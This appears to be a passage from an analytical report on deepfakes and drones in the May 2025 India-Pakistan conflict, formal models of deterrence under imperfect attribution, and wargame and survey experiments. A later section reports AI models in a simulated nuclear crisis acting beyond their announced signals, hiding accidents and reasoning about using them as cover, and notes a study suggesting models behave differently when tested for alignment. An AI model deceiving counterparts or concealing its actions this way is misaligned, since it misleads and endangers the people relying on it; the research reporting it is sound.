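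An account on X said the same day that the video seemed to be AI-altered, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025). The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published a fuller analysis at 1:15 p.m. on 9 May. Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, quotes the forensic expert Hany Farid, who found that the lip movements did not match the sound. Exposing the video therefore took between a few hours and a day, in a conflict that lasted about 88 hours.

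The size of its audience is much less clear. The Alt News and BOOM articles give no viewing figures, and the video also spread on WhatsApp, where outsiders can't count views. Other fakes give some idea of the possible scale. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) reports that an AI-generated image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi got 9.6 million views on X. When the study came out, the image still had no Community Note, a correction that X's users write. Only 73 of the 437 X posts in the study had one. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) reports that a fake video of Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire got more than 344,000 views on Facebook. The number of people who saw each fake was probably smaller, because one person can account for several views.

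A forged admission is more dangerous than a forged boast. People usually believe officials who admit losses, because the admission embarrasses them and they have little reason to invent it. A forger can exploit that trust without suffering the embarrassment. If a fake had shown Chaudhry announcing a missile launch, Indian officers might have had only minutes to respond, while even the first warning on X that it was fake could have taken hours.

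But there is no good evidence that either government acted on the fake. Pakistan knew what its spokesman had said, and India had radar data and other intelligence on aircraft losses. The greater risk was probably indirect, since false reports of victory can make the public less willing to accept a ceasefire. White warns against exaggerating the effect of misinformation on military operations. AI was also only part of the problem, as Khan, Raj and Khan found that both sides' supporters mostly reused old footage, some of it from Gaza and Ukraine.

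Chaudhry's real statements may have caused more confusion than the fake video of him. He was among the officials who denied Pakistan's drone attacks, and at about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May he said that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian territory, mostly in the city of Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile launches, or may have misread signs of the Indian strikes that followed less than an hour later. Checking that the voice in a video was Chaudhry's would not have shown whether the spokesman's claim was true.

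Forgeries continued after the ceasefire. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes a coordinated campaign against India that included fake remarks attributed to the head of the Indian air force. That coordination doesn't show that a government ran the campaign. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* that public social media data often cannot establish whether a state was involved.

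### Whether drones made the conflict safer

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, an image popularised by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. If drones add a rung below air strikes by crewed aircraft, a government can respond to an attack without risking its pilots or causing much damage.

The conflict gives some support to this view. No crewed aircraft is known to have crossed the border, and the drones' warheads were small. The Yiha-III, the largest Pakistani drone that Clary could identify from debris in India, carried at most a tenth as much explosive as a BrahMos. White observes that neither military reacted to the nightly drone flights with extreme alarm, and thinks drones might be useful in future conflicts without causing much escalation. *South Asia's Nuclear Restraint Persists*, in The Wire, likewise places the drone raids on the middle rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder.

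White also sees dangers. Drones occupy a "murky middle ground" between artillery, which the two armies often exchange in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles. Officials sometimes used the words "drone" and "missile" loosely, which could make a limited attack sound like a much bigger one. And a drone that destroys an important radar may look like preparation for a larger assault. India's drones attacked air defences on 8 and 9 May 2025, and a larger assault did follow on 10 May, when its missiles hit air bases.

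Other analysts are more pessimistic. Modern Diplomacy argues that drones have compressed the escalation ladder, and a Tufts University political scientist, writing in Dawn (2025), describes its lower rungs as "cluttered" with drones and manufactured triumphs. Rabia Akhtar, in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, sees little margin for error in future conflicts between the two countries, though she is concerned about modern weapons and high-alert postures in general. McClafferty thinks both governments took greater risks because each believed it could control escalation. One of her interviewees expects the next confrontation to begin where this one ended.

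India's explanation supports the pessimists. Its director-general of air operations said that "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones had led India to strike "where it would hurt". If so, even drones that did hardly any damage helped bring on the missile strikes. But the conflict might have escalated even without the drones. On the evening of 9 May Pakistan's spokesman was still promising to respond to India's earlier attacks, and without drones Pakistan might have responded with aircraft or missiles two days sooner. One conflict can't settle this, so researchers have turned to the experiments described later.

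There is a stronger case that drones made the fighting harder to stop. Pakistan could deny its raids because they left so little damage, and the two sides then disagreed about who was retaliating against whom. Clary argues that by the night of 9 May neither could have been sure "whose turn it was". This uncertainty matters when each government says it will stop as soon as the other does. The lack of alarm also had a drawback. On 8 May, after the first drone exchanges, US Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", and Washington began pressing for a ceasefire only after it received alarming intelligence the next day.

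## A mathematical model of deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

India published little evidence when it accused Pakistan of sponsoring the Pahalgam attack, but Pakistan's record made the accusation easier to believe. A bad record also matters to other states, because anyone planning an attack can guess who will be blamed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this effect mathematically. The paper focuses on cyberattacks, citing Solar Sunrise and the attack on the Winter Olympics, but the model could apply to any attack whose author is in doubt.

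### The players and their choices

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a clue, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The clue can mislead in three ways. It may suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), suggest no attack when there was one (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification).

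An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from retaliating against the attacker, but y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent party, which is a loss because y is less than 1. The defender loses more from being attacked than it can gain by retaliating.

The defender works out who is guilty with the updating rule from the beginning, extended to several suspects. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any clue, that attacker i has attacked. This is the chance that i gets an opportunity multiplied by the chance that it takes it. Let a₀ be the probability that nobody has attacked. After clue s, the probability that i is guilty is

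βᵢ(s) = aᵢπᵢ(s) / [a₀π₀(s) + a₁π₁(s) + … + aₙπₙ(s)]

where n is the number of possible attackers, πᵢ(s) is the chance of seeing the clue if i attacked, and π₀(s) is the chance of seeing it if nobody did.

Retaliating against i brings the defender y minus the probability that i is innocent. It therefore retaliates if

βᵢ(s) > 1 − y

If y is 1/4, for example, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

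The attacker compares its gain with how much an attack would increase its risk of retaliation. It attacks if

xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after clue s. The subtraction is there because a false alarm can bring retaliation on a state that did nothing. The more likely that is, the less a state gains by behaving well.

### Why one aggressive state makes the others bolder

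Suspicion depends partly on how often the defender expects each state to attack. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after any clue and suspect the others less. The defender then retaliates less often against the others, so they attack more, even though their aims haven't changed.

In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. The numbers are invented. Each attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. The table shows how likely each clue is.

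| What happens | No sign of an attack | Clue pointing to Israel | Clue pointing to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel attacks | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia attacks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An attack is worth 1 to Israel 80 per cent of the time and 1/2 otherwise. It is worth 1 to Saudi Arabia half the time and 1/4 otherwise. At first, each attacks only when the attack is worth 1. Before any clue, the probability of an Israeli attack is therefore 1/3 × 0.8, or 27 per cent, and that of a Saudi attack is 1/3 × 0.5, or 17 per cent. If Iran sees the clue pointing to Israel, the probability of Israel's guilt is

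(0.267 × 2/3) / (0.267 × 2/3 + 0.167 × 1/3) = 76 per cent

This is just enough for Iran to retaliate. Israel then faces retaliation after two-thirds of its attacks, so it has no net gain from an attack worth only 1/2.

Now suppose that Saudi Arabia becomes more aggressive, and an attack is always worth 1 to it. The probability of a Saudi attack doubles to 33 per cent. The same clue now implies only a 62 per cent probability that Israel is guilty, so Iran no longer retaliates when it sees that clue. Israel can therefore attack safely even when it gains only 1/2. The total probability of an attack on Iran rises from 43 to 67 per cent. Most of the increase comes from Saudi Arabia, but 7 percentage points come from Israel, which is no more hostile than before.

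This feedback has a limit because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would be at least as suspect as before and face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

The model suggests that a defender shouldn't focus only on its worst enemies. In *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky told MIT News that instinctively retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

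When the model includes false flags, an attacker is most likely to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to copy. North Korea fitted this description well in 2018, since it had a reputation for hacking and samples of its code were public. Baliga and colleagues also suggest that North Korea's activity helped make Russia more aggressive. The Olympic attack is weak evidence for that, because although the Russian hackers wanted cover, they might have attacked the Games without it.

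### When better attribution weakens deterrence

In the model, some improvements in a defender's evidence always deter attackers, but others can encourage them.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never weaker | Each clue is more likely to mean a real attack, so the defender retaliates more readily |
| More attacks detected, with culprits as easy to identify as before | Never weaker | This works in the same way as reducing false alarms |
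| More attacks detected, all with clues that clearly identify the culprit | Never weaker | The guilty face more retaliation and the innocent no more than before |
| Attacks go unnoticed that the defender could not have pinned on the culprit | Never weaker | They no longer confuse the evidence against other attackers |
| More attacks detected, with culprits who are hard to identify | Can be weaker | The new detections make existing clues ambiguous |
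| A good clue becomes more precise | Can be weaker | The defender expects better evidence and hesitates when it is missing |

Baliga and colleagues apply the fourth row, the strangest, to Solar Sunrise. If American analysts had been unable to notice independent hackers, they could have been surer that an intrusion they did notice came from a state such as Iraq. But real defenders also detect intrusions to stop them and repair the weakness, a benefit the model doesn't count separately.

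The Iranian example shows how detecting more attacks can backfire. Suppose the original numbers hold, except that Iran now detects the one-third of Israeli attacks it used to miss, and these produce the clue pointing to Saudi Arabia. At the old rates of attack, the probability of Saudi guilt given that clue falls from 100 to 38 per cent. Iran stops retaliating when it sees the clue, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. This makes the clue pointing to Israel less reliable too, and Iran stops acting on it as well. Iran now detects more attacks but never retaliates, and the probability of an attack again rises to 67 per cent.

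AI could produce this combination if it helped defenders notice more intrusions while attackers came to rely on similar AI tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that attackers' use of similar tools may make attribution harder.

The last row of the table applies even with one attacker. Suppose that North Korea gains 1/3 from attacking the United States, which retaliates if it is more than 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked. An attack leaves traces of North Korean servers 75 per cent of the time, and similar traces appear 25 per cent of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25 per cent of the time. When traces appear, the probability that North Korea attacked is then exactly 50 per cent, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time.

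American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. If they see the server traces without the code, an attack now seems less likely, because a real attack might well have contained it. At the old rate of attack, the probability of an attack given the traces alone is only 40 per cent, which is too low to justify retaliation. The code exposes only one attack in four, too few to outweigh North Korea's gain of 1/3. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until the rate reaches 33 per cent and the traces alone again justify retaliation.

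Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake. A defender that is already nearly sure who attacked retaliates almost every time, so better evidence can hardly increase retaliation, but the defender may hold back when that evidence is missing. This argument depends on attackers knowing, at least roughly, how good the defender's evidence is, and a secret improvement can only help the defender. More accurate retaliation is also valuable in itself, so the defender may gain overall even if it suffers more attacks. The examples prove that better attribution can weaken deterrence, but not how often it does.

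### Committing to retaliate in advance

A defender chooses whether to retaliate after an attack, when it is too late to deter that attack. It weighs only the benefit of hitting the guilty party against the harm of hitting the wrong one, so it retaliates too little to deter as well as it could. A government can partly solve this by adopting a military doctrine or giving commanders authority to respond. In the model, a defender that can bind itself in advance retaliates at least as often after some clues as one that cannot, and no attacker attacks more often.

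But a defender that commits to a policy shouldn't retaliate more after every clue. In another of the paper's examples, a single attacker gets an opportunity half the time. A strong clue appears after half of all attacks and one-sixth of the time when there was no attack. A weak clue appears a third of the time either way. If the defender makes no commitment, the attacker takes every opportunity and the defender retaliates half the time after either clue. The best commitment is to retaliate 75 per cent of the time after the strong clue and never after the weak one, which cuts the overall probability of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent.

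Retaliating after the weak clue can't deter anyone, because the clue is just as likely if the attacker does nothing. Once attacks become rarer, such retaliation would also usually be a mistake. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* (The National Interest), the modellers recommend aggressive retaliation for clearly attributable attacks and "forbearance when they aren't". They would direct the extra retaliation at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones.

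This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. It also suggests a problem with India's policy since May 2025 of treating terrorists and their government sponsors alike, if India applies it without good evidence of sponsorship. But both policies give governments a reason to restrain groups on their own soil, a possible benefit that the model omits.

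In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can. A defender with ambiguous evidence may use the weaker weapon where it would otherwise have used the stronger one, which reduces the punishment an attacker can expect. This is an argument against relying on drones as a safer way to retaliate. But the model leaves out escalation, so it can't show whether the harm from extra attacks outweighs the chance that weaker weapons keep a conflict small.

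### What the model leaves out

The model treats every attack as a choice, so it doesn't cover unintended acts such as a stray missile or an AI agent acting without orders. The closest equivalent is a false alarm, because retaliation can't deter something nobody decided to do. If such accidents became more common, deliberate attackers could more easily pass off their attacks as accidents. In the original North Korean example, raising the false-alarm rate from 25 to 37.5 per cent raises the rate of attack from 25 to 33 per cent. This understates the problem, because a real accident can do as much damage as an attack.

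The game ends once the defender has retaliated, but in reality a wrongly accused state might strike back, and the conflict could spread. Baliga and colleagues point out that misattribution could also contain a conflict, because a state that can't tell who attacked it might not retaliate.

In the model, the defender sees one clue and makes one decision. It can't wait for better evidence, ask the suspect for an explanation or take a limited precaution in the meantime. Those options mattered in many of the real cases, and the time available for them varied. Pakistan had minutes to interpret the missile of 2022, while the Pentagon could spend weeks investigating Solar Sunrise.

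If a mistake could start a nuclear war, the benefit of retaliating is tiny compared with the harm a mistake could do. With y at 0.01, the defender would have to be more than 99 per cent sure. But the model also treats retaliation against the right state as safe, and between nuclear powers it isn't. Schram models that danger in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, where conventional forces affect how long a war lasts and therefore the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

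In the model, each attacker cares about retaliation against itself and gains nothing from seeing another state punished. The model therefore excludes catalytic escalation, in which a third party tries to start a war between two other states. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warns that somebody who wanted a war between the United States and China would have "every reason" to imitate a Chinese hack. The warning is plausible, but it does not follow from the model.

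**Unknown suspects.** This section's model assumes that the defender knows everyone who might have attacked, but a real defender may not. Hugging Face did not have OpenAI's test agents on a list of suspects when it announced its breach. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies the related problem of whether to strike a neighbour when there may be unseen others nearby. In that paper's model, the choice that looks best against the known neighbour is safe to rely on only if the chance of a hidden party acting is below a threshold. Without further assumptions, that threshold is always less than one half.

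### Victims who would rather not accuse anyone

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit will want to retaliate. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Benjamin Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier model, the "blame game", that does not make this assumption. (A different Edwards wrote the study of drones over Europe.) Robert Axelrod, known for his work on the prisoner's dilemma, helped create the model.

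The blame game has one attacker and one victim. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not. Blame can mean a public accusation or a counterattack. A victim gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker but pays C for blaming an invulnerable one, perhaps because it looks weak or suffers further retaliation. Staying silent costs n, mostly through public criticism. If the victim doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces, it should blame only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

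v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

With invented values of C = 6, g = 4 and n = 1, the victim needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming it. If public anger raises n, the loss from staying silent, to 4, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always blames it, but one that knows the attacker is invulnerable does so only if it would lose more by staying silent.

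Edwards, Furnas and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew that Israel was responsible but had no good way to punish it. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence that blaming Israel would have left Syria worse off than staying silent is that Syria stayed silent. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that Iran may have had the same reason not to blame anyone immediately for Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged its nuclear centrifuges. Baliga and colleagues treat Stuxnet as a detection failure, in which Iran thought that faulty parts or incompetence had caused the damage. If they are right, Iran's initial silence is not evidence for or against the blame game, because Iran didn't yet know it had been attacked.

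Edwards, Furnas and colleagues are also sceptical about better attribution, but for a different reason. They use the blame game to argue that it rarely helps a victim, because an invulnerable attacker doesn't care whether the victim knows who it is. But "rarely" seems too strong even in their own model. A vulnerable attacker that would gain 2 from attacking and lose 10 from being blamed will hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the victim knows enough to blame it, so better attribution can deter it. Edwards and colleagues themselves think that two rivals would be safer if both improved their attribution, since a state that can't identify attackers may strike first.

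The paper briefly covers accidents and third parties, either of which can break a peace between two states if the victim wrongly blames its rival and the rival then attacks in return. It also gives an example that supports holding governments responsible for groups on their territory. After Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas accountable, and the paper says Hamas usually restrained the group afterwards.

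### Later models

*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) is the most direct extension. It has a single attacker, so there is no other suspect to blame, but the defender can make claims about its ability to retaliate. Unlike costly signals, these claims take no resources to make, and the attacker can't check them. The defender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed its claims, the defender would always claim to be strong. But it can sometimes deter attacks with claims that are only partly reliable.

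In other cases, the defender does better by attracting more attacks. The working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), gives two reasons. The defender is less likely to retaliate against an innocent party when attacks are common, and its claims can steer attacks towards times when it is strong. This result is of limited use in a crisis between nuclear powers, where governments have much more to fear from an extra attack than the model allows for.

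Two recent papers model in more detail how attackers hide. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, study attacks like Stuxnet that are designed to go unnoticed and leave the victim unsure of its own abilities. Joseph and Malis (2025), in *Cover Stories*, start from the fact that people can often guess from circumstances alone who was behind a covert operation. Their model shows why a government might combine an effective secret operation with an ineffective public one, which gives observers another explanation for the result. Their main example is the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala.

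## Experiments on how people and AI models read signals sent through machines

The mathematical models assume that governments weigh clues correctly and act in their own interest. Researchers have run experiments with security professionals, members of parliament and the public to see what people do in practice, and have recently added AI models as players. In the main studies below, the players know who acted or made the threat, and have to judge what the act or threat meant and how to respond.

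### Wargames with drones and autonomous forces

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put teams of national security professionals through the same crisis, except that the other side shot down their drone in some games and their crewed aircraft in others. Teams that had lost a drone responded with more restraint. The result fits the Indian and Pakistani militaries' muted reaction to drone flights in their May 2025 conflict.

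No crew dies when a drone is lost, so there are no deaths to avenge and restraint is easier. Sending a drone is also a weaker signal than sending pilots, because a government that puts pilots in danger shows that it is willing to lose them. In the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) therefore suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

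The RAND team also ran a wargame about a future conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. The machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. The team concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognising an attempt to de-escalate. This is plausible, because a ship that slows down or turns away may be backing off or moving into a better position, and people use political context to tell the difference.

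This was a single game with imaginary machines, so it can't show how often real machines would misread a retreat. It is better evidence about the players, who treated an autonomy setting as a signal. But a rival can't see a software setting and may learn of it only when the machine fires.

### Automation as a way of tying one's hands

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat believable in a similar way, because the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop it from launching unless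 someone had programmed it to take that into account.

The nearest historical example is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

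A leader who can't back down also can't correct a mistake. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong, a check that an automated launch system would not have had.

A calculation with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a human officer catches 19 of every 20 false alarms.

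| Who launches | Chance of launch if the opponent crosses the line | Chance of a mistaken launch during a 30-day crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A leader, after an officer checks the alarm | 5% | 0.15% |
| A computer, with no check | 90% | 3% |

Automation gives the opponent a much stronger reason to obey, since crossing the line raises the chance of a launch by about 87 percentage points instead of 5. But it also makes a mistaken launch 20 times as likely, and the opponent can't avoid that risk by obeying. If both sides automate, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in the 30 days is nearly 6 per cent.

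CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that a state trying to disrupt a rival's algorithms could blind the rival and set off a "dead-hand" escalation spiral. People seem willing to tamper with nuclear command systems. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues held with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could hack the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this hacking capability launched a nuclear attack.

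### Whether automated threats persuade

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the steering-wheel argument on people in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in another, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

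Explicit threats worked better than the vague one in all three studies. In the first, 35 per cent of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague threat, compared with 56 per cent for an explicit one. The table shows the added effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
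|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to defy it | Strong opposition to defying it was 20%, against 10.9% | Support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

The public version told people that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". When Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence in a second study of about 1,060 people, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. The version the MPs read also left out this sentence.

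The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy a threat without making the threat more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that a computer's involvement would give them a better excuse for backing down. Either is possible, but the effect was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

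The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which removed the hardest problem for anyone making such a threat. A real government would have to prove this to its rivals without showing them how to disable the system. They might not believe even a genuine system was a real threat, because they would expect the government to keep a secret override.

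The drawbacks of automation are easier to see. The threat in the experiment would take effect at the first sign of a NATO missile, so a missile fired by accident, like the one India fired into Pakistan in 2022, could trigger a nuclear launch. A launch system would identify such an accident only if its designers had anticipated the clues.

### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

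On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. It could choose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and each could see what the other had announced and done over the previous five turns. Payne gave the options hidden scores from −95 to 1,000 and counted an action as matching the signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

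| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further than signal | Action fell short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. But in the middle range, from a nuclear demonstration to limited nuclear use, its actions went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see this pattern in the record but did not adapt to it.

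The scoring probably makes the models look more honest at the low end of the scale than they were. A formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion scores 50, so a model that announced a protest and sent troops over the border would count as having done what it announced. Near the top of the scale, adjacent steps are at least 50 points apart.

The signals were also more limited than real ones. According to Payne's description of the turn order, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action, though another passage implies that it saw the signal earlier. If the first description is right, a signal couldn't warn or mislead an opponent before the action it referred to and could only affect the sender's reputation.

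That reputation could still be dangerous. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it built a record of restraint over 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had written that GPT-5.2 seldom carried out its threats, and had predicted a conventional attack.

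Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Payne could observe the opponent's next turn after 28 uses of nuclear weapons, and the opponent de-escalated in only four of those cases. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list of options, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming".

The rules at least partly explain the lack of concessions. The side that escalated further gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and in some scenarios the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to concede. This makes the result weaker evidence of how the models would advise a government whose main aim was to avoid war.

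### How the models treated accidents

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action had changed was told that this was an accident. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

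The game prompted the models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent mistook for a choice might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini planned to take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was.

The other side generally took accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. But he gives examples without counting how often this happened, and the models may have been reasoning sensibly. The games included at least 268 nuclear-level actions, so at most about 17 per cent of them were accidents. Claude's mid-level actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time. If accidents were spread evenly, they could explain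 no more than a quarter of these cases (17 / 70), and an opponent who assumed that Claude had acted deliberately would usually have been right.

In a crisis, an unexpected attack therefore looks more like an accident when it comes from a government that normally does what it says. The government loses this protection if it regularly goes further than it said it would, and a late confession won't restore it.

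Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets" in the other. The game turned each into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. In the third war, Gemini chose all-out attack deliberately.

These were malfunctions in a game between AI models, so they don't show whether people would forgive an AI agent's mistake more readily than a human officer's. The British public's fear of mistaken launches suggests one reason they might, since people who expect automated systems to fail should find a malfunction easier to believe. But they might just as easily blame the government for trusting such a system. A direct test would describe the same attack to two groups and change only whether a person or an AI agent had made the mistake. A similar experiment could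 vary how sure the analysts were of the attacker's identity, to see whether support for retaliation falls gradually or, as the formal model predicts for a rational defender, collapses below some threshold.

### What the same models do in a single decision

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences that increased the pressure. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

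In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using a nuclear weapon, and no other model did so in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

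The country a model advised affected the nuclear share more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Adding the sentences about an existential threat and a strategic strike raised the share significantly for three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the answers for China in a small follow-up test mentioned its no-first-use policy.

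The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that tests a model once could easily miss this. Even in five tests, a model that recommends a nuclear threat 10 per cent of the time on a given question has a 59 per cent chance of never doing so.

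Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so their methods can be compared. The model used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study but recommended their use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. A game offers many chances to use them, but even a 2 per cent chance on each turn would add up to only about 28 per cent over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the way conflicts escalate from turn to turn.

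The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one of two fictional countries had nuclear weapons, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that a model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour elsewhere. League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games.

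Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested the most capable models of late 2026. Jensen and colleagues used newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne did, but the two tests differed too much to tell whether the models had become more restrained. Payne's code is public, so researchers could rerun his games with current models.

### What games and surveys can show about real leaders

Players in wargames and survey respondents risk little or nothing personally, and they don't face the exhaustion or public anger that leaders may face in a real crisis. The percentages from these experiments are therefore not reliable forecasts of what leaders would do. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. If two groups face the same crisis and differ only in whether the lost aircraft had a crew, the lack of real danger affects both groups, so the difference between their responses may still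 hold for real leaders.

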